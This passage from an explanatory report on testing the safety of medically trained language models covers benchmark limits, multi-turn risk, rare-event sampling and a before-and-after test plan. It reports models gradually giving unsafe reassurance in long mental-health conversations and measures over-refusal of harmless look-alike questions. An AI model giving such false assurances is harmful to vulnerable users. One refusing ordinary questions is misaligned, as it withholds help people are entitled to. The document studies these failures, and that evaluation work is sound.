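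According to The Decoder, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on this benchmark, even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the doctors' answers score only 0.437. Scores that low suggest that the rubrics require more than doctors usually write, so beating the doctors does not establish that a model is safer than they are. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models issues the benchmark. The benchmark has 525 tasks in 26 specialties, about 20 per specialty. With 20 tasks and a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is nearly 7 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss a decline in one specialty.

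These benchmarks test health tasks, so they also can't show whether medical training has changed how a model writes code or answers a question about a late parcel.

### Risk that builds over a conversation

Many safety tests use a single message. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a test in which a user says they have just lost their job and asks which New York bridges are more than 25 metres high. Both warning signs are in the same message, but in a real conversation the user might mention the job loss first and ask about bridges an hour later, after asking for help with a CV.

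How well a model does on single messages only partly predicts how well it does in conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' average scores on the two kinds of test had a rank correlation of 0.73, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite came third on single messages and eighth in conversations.

A model's own replies can also contribute to its safety failures. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three models in long mental health conversations and recorded when they first crossed a safety boundary. This took 9.21 turns on average when the pressure followed a fixed progression, and 4.64 when the tester adapted to the model's replies. The most common violation was a definite promise, such as an assurance that there was no risk. A three-turn test would probably have missed most of these failures.

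HealthBench includes conversations with several turns, but the model writes only the final reply. The test can therefore measure whether a model uses earlier information, but not whether its reassurance gradually becomes unsafe over several replies. *MDIA* found that a reference evaluation script removed even the earlier information. The script passed only the user's last message to the model, although the rubric depended on the whole conversation.

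Like the tests, expert preference data often misses problems that develop over many turns. PsyCoPref, for example, consists of single-message pairs.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to address risk that emerges gradually. The company worked with mental health experts to change its policies and training so that ChatGPT would take earlier warning signs into account. It also added short, temporary summaries of safety-relevant facts from previous conversations, for use when there is a serious concern.

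On difficult test cases within one long conversation, safe responses increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, they increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

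The company also checked ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about side effects, but it also shows that a general preference test can miss a large change in rare, dangerous conversations.

### Rare events in real traffic

Real conversations avoid the artificiality of invented prompts, but a random sample contains very few dangerous conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 100 messages in a million show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model handles 10 of those 100 badly, its estimated failure rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, a developer would need about 430 relevant messages for each version, which means sampling about 4.3 million messages before the update and as many after it.

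Developers have too many messages to read, so they use a classifier to find the relevant ones. This introduces a bias that a larger sample does not fix. The classifier is most likely to miss indirect signs of distress, which the chatbot probably also handles worst. Reviewers will then see the easier messages, and the measured failure rate will be too low.

Testers can write 400 conversations for the purpose, which solves the problem of having too few relevant ones. These conversations cannot show how often such cases occur or whether real users write the same way. Developers need real traffic to answer those questions and constructed tests to compare two versions of a model.

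### A test plan for a domain-trained model

The most informative comparison is between the model before and after training, with the same prompts and settings. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version that had supervised training on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, which included handling contradictions and treating demographic groups equally. Testing the medical version alone would not have shown that the training had made it worse. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the training did not use preferences.

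For a model trained on expert preferences, a reasonable plan would have six parts:

| Test | Material | What to compare before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out experts | prompts from the trained domain, with many crises | blind choices, plus separate safety scores |
| Harmless look-alikes | innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones | refusals, and answers that omit essential information |
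| Other specialties | equal numbers of prompts from each | failure rate in each specialty |
| General prompts | everyday advice, coding, translation, dangerous requests from other fields | accuracy, tone and refusals |
| Diversity | 16 answers to each prompt | variety in meaning, and the share that are wrong |
| Long conversations | the same facts in one message, over 5 turns and over 20 | whether the model notices the risk, and when |

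The held-out experts should not have helped label the training data or write its criteria, and ideally should work elsewhere. They should choose between the answers before seeing any rubric, and write down anything important that both answers omit. Otherwise the test will again cover only what the first group of experts thought of.

The diversity test needs both measurements, because a loss of variety matters most if the share of wrong answers also rises.

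Evaluating long conversations requires two formats. In the first, both versions of the model respond to the same fixed transcript, so any difference in their final replies comes from the training. However, the model did not write the earlier replies in that transcript. In the second, each version talks with a simulated user, so its own earlier replies can lead it to a bad position, as happened with Cheng's model. But the two conversations soon diverge, which makes the comparison noisier. Presenting the same facts in a single message helps distinguish a failure to recognise the danger from a failure to connect facts across turns.

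The harmless look-alikes show how many prompts such a test needs. Suppose the original model refuses 5% of them and the developer wants to detect a rise to 10%. Both versions answer every prompt, so only the prompts on which they differ are informative. Let $p_1$ be the share that only the trained model refuses and $p_0$ the share that only the original refuses. The number of prompts needed is approximately

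$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big(p_1 + p_0 - (p_1 - p_0)^2\big)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $p_1$ is 7% and $p_0$ is 2%, then

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 274$$

So 300 prompts would be enough, and the developer could expect the new version to refuse about 21 prompts that the old one answered and answer about 6 that the old one refused. If the two versions were tested on different prompts, each would need about 430. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 7.5%, would take about 800 shared prompts if $p_0$ stayed at 2%.

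A developer who wants to test each of ten specialties separately needs 300 prompts per specialty. Ten comparisons also carry a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer should use new prompts to retest any specialty that looks worse.

For one specialty, the two versions would produce 600 answers. A clinician spending two minutes on each could read them all in 20 hours, compared with the 632 hours that physicians spent on the training data for *ClinAlign*.
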